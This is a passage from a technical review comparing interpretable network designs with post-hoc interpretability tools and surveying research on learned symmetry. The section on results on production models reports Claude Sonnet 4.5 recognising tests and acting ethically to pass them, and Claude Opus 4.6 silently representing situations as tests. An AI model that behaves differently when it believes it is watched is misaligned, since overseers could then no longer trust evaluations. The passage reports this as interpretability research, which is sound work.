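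The formula also ignores signs. Suppose that the named concepts add 5 points to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The final score of 1 then equals the residual's contribution, but the formula gives the concepts' share as 10/11, or 91%. The release announcement reports a more direct test, in which removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two concept parts together provide most of what the model needs for those benchmarks, though it doesn't separate the contribution of named concepts from that of discovered ones.

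Changing a concept should also change the text. Guide Labs tried this after the main training run by adding a concept's vector to the state in the transformer's layers, for 72 randomly chosen concepts. It scored the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read:

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
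| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Simply asking for the concept worked better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such changes in training. After Guide Labs trained the model to respond to them, the combined score rose to 1.15. So a vector with a known meaning at the end of the network didn't automatically have the same effect in earlier layers.

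Suppressing a concept caused a different problem. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for a concept about publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the vector had been lowering their probability. The company now subtracts only the contributions that make a word more likely. This fixes the side effect, but the concept's label still describes only part of what the vector does.

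A forum comment titled *Steerling-8B*, like the announcement, objects that training a model's units to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labeled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong if taken literally, because each concept's contribution to a score is an exact part of the sum. But the objection is reasonable if "decision" means the reasoning before the sum. When asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, Steerling advised spreading the risk, and its explanation for part of the answer listed "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These are plausible topics for the passage, but they would fit the opposite advice almost as well.

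The choice between the two was made before the concepts, in the 32 transformer layers that contain most of the model's weights. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and says it doesn't claim that people can understand the entire model. An explanation in terms of concepts can help someone check what a passage draws on, or correct it, without reverse engineering the model. But someone who wants to know how the model computes its answers still has nearly all of the reverse engineering left to do.

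### Starting from a known algorithm

A designer can also fix what the layers *do* by starting training from weights that already carry out an algorithm people understand. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that basing only the architecture on an algorithm isn't enough. Ordinary training can move the weights so far that they no longer carry out the algorithm, even though the arrangement of the layers hasn't changed.

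Their network starts as a *scattering transform*, a standard method for describing textures. It works as follows:

1. Slide small striped patterns, called *wavelets*, over the image. Each has a fixed width and angle.
2. Record how strong the response is at each point, ignoring its sign.
3. Apply the wavelets again to these maps of responses, to measure how the striping itself varies.
4. Average the results over a large area.

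Each number at the end has a known meaning, such as the amount of fine vertical striping in the image. A final layer, which has to be trained, uses these numbers to name the texture. The researchers then trained the whole network with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. They also proved a bound on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound grows in proportion to the distance the weights may move and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images, so doubling the distance requires about four times as many images for the same guarantee.

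They tested the method on two collections of textures (DTD and SuroTex), satellite images (EuroSAT) and photographs of materials (MINC-2500). These are the percentages of correct answers with all the training data:

| | DTD | SuroTex | EuroSAT | MINC-2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unchanged, only the final layer trained | 35.4 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 40.6 |
| Trained from the algorithm, strong penalty | 40.8 | 97.6 | 92.0 | 50.0 |
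| Trained from the algorithm, no penalty | 43.3 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 57.2 |
| Same network, random start | 34.1 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 55.4 |
| Wavelets unchanged, extra trained layers | 21.9 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 69.6 |

Starting from the algorithm helped most when data was scarce. With 0.5% of the satellite images, the network got 65% right without the penalty and 63% with it, compared with 45% from a random start. With all the data, staying close to the algorithm lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points. The drop was largest on MINC-2500, whose photographs look least like textures. A network that kept its wavelets fixed but added ordinary trained layers did far better there.

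Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets. For each filter, they found the best-fitting wavelet and compared its width, angle and frequency with those of the original. These hardly changed with the strong penalty, but changed considerably without it on every dataset except the satellite images. Filters trained from a random start did not meet even a basic requirement for wavelets, that their positive and negative parts cancel out.

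This is a stronger kind of interpretability than named concepts at the end of an opaque network, because the analyst knows roughly what every filter computes. But the known algorithm explains only what the network could do before its filters were trained. On MINC-2500, the strongly penalized network scored about 9 points higher than the unchanged algorithm, and that gain comes from its departures from the algorithm. Training also let the network combine information from channels that the original transform keeps separate, which a check on individual filters might not reveal. To explain the gain, an analyst would have to study how the weights changed, although she would at least know their starting values.

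The method also needs a good algorithm to start from. Researchers had studied the statistics of textures since the 1960s, but nobody has a comparable algorithm for writing text or holding a conversation.

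## The case for interpreting ordinary networks after training

Nearly all language models are dense transformers, because that design performs well. People who favor post-hoc interpretation therefore argue that researchers should study dense transformers directly. A constrained network may be easier to interpret, but it gives only indirect evidence about the models people use, and developers have little reason to switch to it.

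### Why developers would resist a constraint

Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that asking companies to pay for readability would be "a tough sell". If an ordinary training run cost $10 million, a design that needed 5% more computing power would add $500,000, and one that needed 100 times as much, the low end of Gao and colleagues' estimate for weight-sparse models, would bring the total to $1 billion. The developer would also pay more every time someone used the model, and a competitor could spend the same money on a more capable one. Elhage and colleagues made an exception for changes that greatly improve interpretability and only slightly reduce performance.

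Costs have not fallen enough since then to change this. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues acknowledge that models designed to be readable have improved, but they see no evidence that such designs are on course to be affordable for the most capable systems. Even an inexpensive technique can be inconvenient to adopt. In a companion post, the team discusses methods that use a model's activations to guide its training. It expects that developers would want to see significant success before adopting these methods, because they require large changes to standard training software. The same reasoning applies to a constraint like weight sparsity, but much less to a new activation function, which changes only a few lines of code.

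A second objection is that findings about an unusual network may not carry over to ordinary ones. Google DeepMind's team leaves toy models and tiny language models off its list of recommended settings because researchers can too easily study quirks that won't generalize. Softmax linear units, for example, lost most of their benefit between 40-layer and 64-layer models. Small models also lack some of the behavior people want explained, so a model trained on children's stories can't help anyone find out why a chatbot behaves better when it recognizes a test.

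### A funder's high bar

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) shows how these objections affect funding. It describes 21 areas of technical AI safety research in which the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to make grants. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for "more transparent architectures" and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to choose a different area. It explained that the topic was promising in the abstract but had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It worried that it might lack the expertise to recognize the useful proposals.

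Open Philanthropy saw value in simple, transparent models as stand-ins for opaque ones. It said that a model close to today's best language models is more likely to become competitive and to produce findings that transfer, while a model that differs more can be much easier to interpret. It was willing to fund projects at various points between these extremes.

Open Philanthropy's examples include removing superposition, as Elhage and colleagues tried to do, and making layers easier to analyze mathematically, as Pearce and colleagues did. Another idea was to reward a network during training for doing as much of its computation as possible in the early layers. The late layers would then contain only the more sophisticated circuits, which researchers could study separately. A more radical idea was to replace some layers with plain-English questions about the text, have another language model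 answer them, and feed the answers into the next layer. Open Philanthropy thought such a network would currently be too expensive to train.

Applicants had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million weights. They also had to test directly whether the new design was easier to interpret. For a small change, they could apply an established technique to the new model and an ordinary one and compare the results. For a larger change, they could look for behavior that was easier to explain in the new model, or show that it helped with a practical task. Rewriting part of a network in words or as a logical circuit would not count by itself, since one can also describe a matrix multiplication in words.

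The first requirement is modest, and both the softmax linear unit models and Steerling-8B are far larger than Pythia-70m. The second is harder to meet. Elhage and colleagues ran a direct comparison, but nobody seems to have run one for looped models or for networks with built-in rotations. The guide is one funder's judgment, and it predates both Steerling-8B and OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

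People who study ordinary networks often use sparse autoencoders. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe how researchers attach one to a single place in a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. If the model's activations at that place are the vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

*a* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The matrix *E* and the thresholds *b* determine how active each dictionary entry is, and each *d* is the direction that belongs to an entry. The dictionary has many more entries than *x* has numbers. Training adjusts *E*, *b* and the directions to minimize

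(squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes activity so that only a few entries are active at once. Researchers then look at the text that activates an entry and try to name the entry.

The two-neuron layer that stored cat, car and boat as three arrows shows how an autoencoder helps and where it fails. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these arrows and measures how far *x* lies along each one. For a picture of a cat, *x* is (1, 0). The cat entry has an activation of 1 and the others 0, so the autoencoder reproduces *x* exactly, and the analyst can identify the cat, which would not be possible from either neuron alone.

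For a picture with a cat and a car, *x* is (0.5, 0.87). Both dictionary entries have an activation of 0.5, and adding the entries scaled by these activations gives (0.25, 0.43), half of the original vector. Doubling the entries' activations would fix this picture but make the reconstruction wrong for a picture with a single cat. The missing half is an example of *approximation error*, the part of the network's activations that the dictionary doesn't reproduce.

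### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active but not how the model computed them. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features that led to one particular output, with the strength of each connection. To make one, researchers usually take these steps:

1. Train a transcoder for each feed-forward step, so that a few active features produce approximately the same output as the original neurons.
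2. Run one prompt and record which features are active. Keep the attention pattern that the original model used, and record whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce as a separate error.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature contributes to each later one. This is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a *virtual weight*, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.
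4. Start from the output, trace the contributions backwards and discard the small ones.

Suppose a prompt about Italian money activates an "Italy" feature at 2 and a "currency" feature at 1.5, and their virtual weights to a later "lira" feature are 0.6 and 0.4. The "Italy" feature then contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the "lira" feature, twice as much as the "currency" feature, which contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

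Because step 2 keeps the attention pattern fixed, such a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) addresses this in GPT-2 with additional transcoders for the queries and keys that determine attention. Typically only 10 to 20 of these transcoders' features are active for each token, so an analyst can list the pairs of query and key features that draw the model's attention to a word. However, GPT-2 is much smaller than a production model, and either kind of graph covers only the prompt it was made from.

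### Results on production models

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used dictionary features to explain a puzzling behavior of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly available Anthropic model. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers found that harm-detection features on the key side of certain attention heads interacted with a refusal feature on the query side, reducing the attention these heads paid to the correct answer. The model's correct answers had fallen from 129 to 62. Suppressing that single refusal feature raised them to 120, bringing accuracy back to 93%. The work is preliminary, but the recovery is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers.

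A simpler tool, the *steering vector*, produced a more consequential result when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

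Google DeepMind had mixed results with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. But they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a person, or a goal that researchers had hidden in a model to test their tools.

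Newer tools explain activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

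Post-hoc tools are also easy to replace. Developers have to choose a constraint before an expensive training run, but they can apply a better tool to a model they already have. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid had used on looped models. Their version groups similar activations, fits the lens to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It is still one linear map per layer, so researchers can substitute it for the old lens without changing anything else.

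### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

An even stronger argument against constraints is that ordinary networks may not need them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, and he and Olah had found the well-known circuit in which a car feature seems to spread over several dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those neurons, and that he knows of no second published example.

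He attributes the messy late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100% with ordinary architectural improvements that other designers had made for performance, and with no change in size or training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller networks, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

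Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) By contrast, an OpenAI project he had started found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

These audits are preliminary, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the numbers depend on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in their own test over a similar issue, so the 90% figure needs a blinded comparison before it can be treated as strong evidence.

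In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a dictionary. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behavior that further training had hidden. If results like these hold up, superposition is a smaller problem than the designers of constraints against it thought. But a large model would still have millions of densely connected neurons to interpret.

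### What research groups now work on

The leading groups have moved toward ordinary models partly because their goals have changed. Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse engineer neural networks completely. It now considers this far out of reach and prefers problems where researchers can check whether an explanation is useful. In its companion post, the team describes interpretability as good at qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise".

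A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been to decompose models fully into understandable parts, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. The team also investigates real incidents of unwanted behavior, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

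An investigator in such a case needs to examine the model that misbehaved, so a more readable model with different weights is of little use. This is probably the best argument for post-hoc interpretation. But neither statement shows that post-hoc tools can do what constraints are supposed to make possible. Both teams have put less emphasis on complete explanations, and constraints mainly attract people who still want them. Google DeepMind's team still calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several, to be judged by its practical results.

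### What the tools leave out

Supporters of constraints can point out that post-hoc tools leave part of the computation unexplained. Google DeepMind's team reports that approximation error "shows no signs of going away". Open Philanthropy made the same complaint in its guide, although it considered sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough. Even a small error could matter a lot if it contained the feature an auditor was looking for.

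The features may also partly reflect the tool used to find them. Open Philanthropy noted that the penalty on activity seems to favor very specific features over general ones. Suppose a network stores "red" and "round" as two perpendicular directions, and the two often occur together with a strength of 1 each. Separate dictionary entries for them have a total activation of 2, but a single entry pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same vector with an activation of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favors an entry for "red and round", even if the network treats the two properties separately. A circuit made of such entries could predict the network's output well and still describe steps the network doesn't take. Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

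Even perfect features would leave a problem, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The features still have to interact through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. In the cat, car and boat example, suppose a later layer reads the features along the same three arrows. The virtual weight from "cat" to the later "boat" feature is the dot product of their arrows, −0.5, even if the network has no use for a connection between cats and boats. All six links between different features have this value. Turner and colleagues call such links *interference weights* when they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

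Anthropic's researchers had seen signs of the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. An attribution graph for one prompt leaves out these unused weights, but an analyst who wants a description that holds for every prompt has to separate them from the ones the model uses. In a weight-sparse network, training removes most connections. Turner and colleagues hope to do something similar after training, by identifying and deleting the interference weights. So far they have studied this in a one-layer transformer.

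Constrained models have some of these problems too. Drori's experiments showed that pruning can find circuits that a weight-sparse model doesn't use, and Steerling-8B has a residual that its concepts don't explain. But a constraint can guarantee some facts about the network itself, such as that two neurons have no direct connection, while a dictionary is always an approximation.

### Constraints that come almost free

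A compromise would be to use constraints that developers might adopt for other reasons. Convolution is the classic example, and the changes to InceptionV1 that Cammarata tested may be another.

Developers could look for such cases deliberately. They already compare many small variants of a design before a large training run, and some of these perform almost equally well. They could choose among those by measuring how well standard interpretability tools work on each. Bilinear layers would be a reasonable candidate because they have reduced performance only slightly in tests so far. The chosen model would stay close enough to an ordinary transformer for existing tools to work on it, and researchers could study the deployed model itself instead of relying on a bridge from a sparse one.

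Changes made for performance can make models harder to understand. Google DeepMind's team thinks developers will probably move eventually to models that reason in vectors instead of words, because vectors can carry much more information than tokens. People could no longer check such a model's reasoning by reading it, so researchers would need a way to translate the vectors into language.

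## Do ordinary networks learn the symmetry without being made to?

If ordinary training already produces nearly symmetric weights, an analyst can use the symmetry without a special architecture, and building it in should barely hurt performance. But if the learned copies are inexact, finding and explaining the exceptions could take as long as studying each neuron separately. The feature families in InceptionV1 show that some symmetry forms without being built in, but they don't show how exact it is or how much of a network it covers.

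### Symmetric networks with asymmetric layers

A network trained on photographs and their mirror images usually gives each pair the same label, but this doesn't guarantee that each of its layers is equivariant. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives the counterexample of a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one hidden neuron with the activation ReLU(*x*₁), which the output layer multiplies by 0. The output is always 0, so swapping the inputs never changes it. But the swap changes the hidden activation from ReLU(*x*₁) to ReLU(*x*₂), and the second value can't be calculated from the first.

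This neuron does nothing, so setting its incoming weights to zero would make the layer symmetric without changing the output. But idle neurons do occur in real networks, and Bökman and Kahl also describe a more natural case. Suppose every training picture with an arrow pointing left also contains one pointing right. A network that detects only left-pointing arrows will then treat each picture and its mirror image alike. If the network is small, adding detectors for right-pointing arrows would use up neurons needed for something else.

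When the layers of a ReLU network *are* equivariant, the symmetry can act on neurons only by reordering them and multiplying their activations by positive numbers. No other invertible linear transformation applied before a ReLU has a matching transformation after it. Mirroring an image must therefore swap activations between neurons, as it does for the detectors of left- and right-facing dog heads.

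### Averaging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks end up close to networks with mirror symmetry built in if their training data contains mirrored images as often as the originals. Their argument compares a network with a hypothetical second one that starts with the same random filters, each flipped left to right, and is trained on the same images in the same order, also flipped. After training, the second network is an exact flipped copy of the first, and training was equally likely to produce either one.

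Rahim Entezari and colleagues had earlier conjectured that two networks trained on the same data differ mainly in the order of their neurons. If so, reordering the twin's neurons should make it nearly identical to the original. Nearly every filter in the original must then be symmetric or have a mirrored partner.

To test this, Bökman and Kahl reordered the flipped copy of a network to match the original as well as possible, averaged the two sets of weights, and measured how much accuracy the averaged network lost. With exact partners, averaging would change nothing. These are the results for a convolutional network called VGG11 on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

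| Training | Accuracy | Change in output when the image is flipped | Share of accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Flipped images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Flipped images and a penalty for treating them differently | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

Training on flipped images without the penalty produced partners that were similar but not identical. Adding the penalty made them nearly identical, and applying it only after the first fifth of training didn't reduce accuracy.

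A larger network, ResNet50, gave similar results on ImageNet. Averaging lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 20 points in earlier work that averaged two separately trained ResNet50s. Versions that learned without labels lost more, between 8% and 17% of their accuracy, even though their training also encouraged them to ignore flips. The conjecture therefore seems roughly right for mirroring in networks trained on labelled photographs. An analyst could use the explanation of one neuron as a good first guess about its partner, but would still have to check it.

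### When symmetry must extend to every layer

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network that is exactly equivariant as a whole has equivariant layers. The main assumption is *identifiability*, which means that the function a network computes determines its weights, except for changes that cancel out between one layer and the next. For example, the neurons in a layer can be reordered if the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. The theorem also allows for idle and duplicate neurons.

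The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a network that ignores mirroring:

1. Flip every filter in the first layer. This has the same effect as flipping the image.
2. Since the network ignores flips, the new weights compute the same function as the old ones.
3. By identifiability, the new weights must be the old ones up to changes that cancel out, such as a reordering of the neurons.
4. The flipped filters are therefore the original filters in a different order, so every filter is symmetric or has a mirrored partner. The later layers must undo the reordering, which makes their weights symmetric as well.

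A network of this kind can be exactly equivariant only if its layers are equivariant. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, but not for deep ReLU networks in general.

One obstacle is that ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, so two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a number through the activation function unchanged. Suppose a network has to reproduce its two inputs, and its hidden neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁), ReLU(−*x*₁), ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂). The next layer can recover *x*₁ from the first pair and *x*₁ + *x*₂ from the second, then subtract to get *x*₂. Swapping the inputs always swaps the outputs, so the network is equivariant. But the inputs (2, 5) give the hidden activations (2, 0, 7, 0), while (5, 2) gives (5, 0, 7, 0), which isn't a reordering of the same values. No hidden neuron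 computes ReLU(*x*₂), so an analyst would find no partner for the first neuron.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw the same thing in small networks trained to either reproduce or classify CIFAR10 images. In the second half of training, they penalized the networks for treating mirror images differently. With tanh after the first layer, most of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its signs reversed. With GeLU, which satisfies the same identity as ReLU, many filters in the network that reproduced images had a negative copy instead.

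The researchers also looked for the linear map that best predicts the activations for a mirrored image from those for the original. The table shows the typical relative error of this map on new inputs:

| | Reproducing, tanh | Reproducing, GeLU | Classifying, tanh | Classifying, GeLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first activation function | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| After the next layer of weights | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

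As in the example with four neurons, the symmetry was much clearer after the next layer of weights had recombined the pieces. In another network, which had eight attention heads, most heads mirrored their attention pattern when the image was flipped, and two traded places.

The theorem is of limited use for analyzing today's networks. It requires exact equivariance, which training rarely produces, and it doesn't cover the *skip connections* that add each transformer layer's input to its output. It also doesn't show which transformation the hidden layers will use, or whether training will find a symmetric solution.

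### Early measurements

In *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Tomasz Motyka, a master's student in Delft, measured symmetry inside trained convolutional networks. His score was the correlation between the activations for a transformed image and the transformed activations for the original. He scored each neuron against itself, to detect symmetric filters, and against its best match in the same layer, to detect filters that are transformed copies of each other. Smaller networks were more equivariant to shifts, as were networks trained on randomly cropped images. A penalty for breaking the symmetry made no difference in the early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with Bökman and Kahl's later result for mirroring, though they used a different measure. Motyka thought exact copies were very unlikely, because each filter starts from different random weights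 and receives different updates.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, used an improved measure of equivariance and confirmed that networks learn more of it when they have smaller capacity, train on transformed images, or use convolutions. They also found some evidence that networks more equivariant to shifts are more accurate on ImageNet.

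The largest early survey, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022), covered 410 trained image classifiers. Its measure is based on very small movements. Let *T*ₜ shift an image by a distance *t*. Apply the shift, run the network, undo the shift on the output, and ask how fast the result changes as *t* moves away from zero:

*Lf*(*x*) = d/d*t* [*T*₋ₜ *f*(*T*ₜ *x*)] at *t* = 0.

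This rate of change is the *Lie derivative*, and it is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. A classifier's scores have no position, so there is no shift to undo in the output. If shifting a picture by 0.01 pixels changes a score from 2.000 to 2.003, the derivative is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3. Gruver and colleagues square these derivatives and average them over the outputs and many images. They can also calculate how much each layer contributes to the error, by multiplying the error it introduces by the amount the later layers magnify it.

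More accurate classifiers were generally more equivariant. Among equally accurate classifiers, convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens. This is surprising because convolution is designed to be equivariant to shifts.

Gruver and colleagues attribute the error to *aliasing*, which occurs when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. For example, if a layer keeps every second pixel of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the result is 0, 0, 0. Activation functions also contribute by creating detail too fine for the grid. A filter designed to prevent aliasing reduced the error in one network, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more.

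These findings seem to conflict with the Delft results, in which smaller networks were more equivariant. This may be because Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance in the final scores, while Motyka measured it in the intermediate layers and found that mainly the last layer's equivariance correlated with accuracy. A large network may give very consistent answers without having equivariant hidden layers, and an analyst has to explain the hidden layers.

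Learned equivariance was also weaker on unfamiliar data. In Gruver and colleagues' tests, both convolutional networks and transformers had larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images.

### Right answers for different reasons

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) found a network that learned to give consistent answers when its input was rotated, without computing them in a consistent way. They trained fully connected networks to recognize handwritten digits at four rotations. For each answer, they made a *saliency map*, which shows the pixels that affected the answer most. They then turned the maps upright and scored their similarity. A score of 1 means that the network relied on the same parts of the digit at every rotation.

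| | Accuracy | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network, trained on rotated digits | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs | 87.9% | 0.95 |

The ordinary network was almost as accurate as the one with tied weights, but it apparently learned a separate set of features for each rotation. Working out how it recognizes an upright 4 would therefore have taught an analyst little about how it recognizes a sideways one.

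The penalty fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. Moskalev and colleagues argue that a network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to every change in its input, including changes that matter.

These results are much less encouraging than Bökman and Kahl's, but the experiments differ in ways that probably matter. Moskalev's networks had no convolutions, and they had to learn four rotations instead of one flip. Photographs also contain many natural mirror images, whereas people rarely write digits sideways.

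### Better measures of hidden layers

Symmetry is hard to measure in hidden layers because nobody knows in advance how their activations should change when the input is transformed. The Lie derivative method assumes that hidden activations either stay the same or move across the image with the input. In a steerable network, rotating the image can also mix activations across neurons, and the method wrongly counts this mixing as an error.

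Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this assumption by comparing examples with one another. If turning every input only reorders or rotates the activations, two examples that were similar before the turn will be equally similar afterwards. Their score, based on a method called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when the whole pattern of similarities stays the same. They tested both methods on networks that process sets of points, one of which had exact rotational symmetry. In this table, lower numbers are supposed to mean more equivariance:

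| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated inputs | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotated inputs | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative method ranked the symmetric network last and the untrained one first, because the untrained network's activations barely responded to anything. This casts doubt on some measurements of hidden layers, but less on Gruver and colleagues' main comparison, since a classifier's final scores should stay the same when the input is transformed.

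Schlesinger and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on six kinds of task, including image recognition and predicting fluid flow. Training on rotated inputs made the last layer more equivariant for most of the tasks, but not for coloring black-and-white pictures. The new score can miss a symmetry that distorts the distances between examples, and a score of 1 doesn't prove that the activations follow a consistent rule.

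*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores equivariance and invariance separately. In image classifiers, equivariance fell and invariance rose with depth, and training on transformed images strengthened both. Early layers are therefore a better place to look for families of copies.

### Symmetry without copies

A network can also learn a symmetry without forming families. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to recognize three-dimensional shapes, treating each point of a shape as one token. The models easily learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size. Combinations of these were harder to ignore, and transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, were harder still.

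The researchers then looked at how the models did it:

- **Rotation.** Attention scores depend on products between pairs of points, and a dot product doesn't change when both points turn together. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. After a quarter turn they are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and it is still 0.6. The trained models' attention patterns hardly changed under rotation.
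- **Shifts.** All tokens often paid attention to the same point, and the attention output tended to oppose the tokens' own vectors. This fits a model that measures positions relative to a landmark. If the landmark is at (1, 1) and another point at (3, 2), the difference is (2, 1) wherever the shape moves.
- **Size.** LayerNorm divides out the overall size of its input.

A mechanism like this may help an analyst even more than a family of copies, because one short explanation covers every rotation or shift. But an analyst who looked only for transformed copies would miss it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found the mechanisms by examining activations and training simplified models. They have not yet intervened in the full models to test whether the mechanisms play a causal role.

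### Building the symmetry into the autoencoder

Erdogan and Lucic leave the network unchanged and build the symmetry into the sparse autoencoder that analyzes it. They first tried this on a toy problem in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Each artificial image contained four shapes, one per quarter, drawn from eight kinds. They trained one fully connected and one convolutional network to compress and reproduce these images, and recorded the 256 activations in the middle layer.

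They then looked for a single matrix *M* that turns the activations for any image into the activations for that image rotated a quarter turn. In a layer with four curve detectors, each rotated a quarter turn from the last, *M* would move each activation to the next detector, so (1, 0, 0, 0) would become (0, 1, 0, 0).

The learned matrix accounted for almost 99% of the variation in the rotated activations. The assumption that rotation leaves the activations unchanged accounted for only 5% in the convolutional network and 49% in the fully connected one. Rotation therefore changed the activations in a very regular way.

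The autoencoder uses this matrix as follows:

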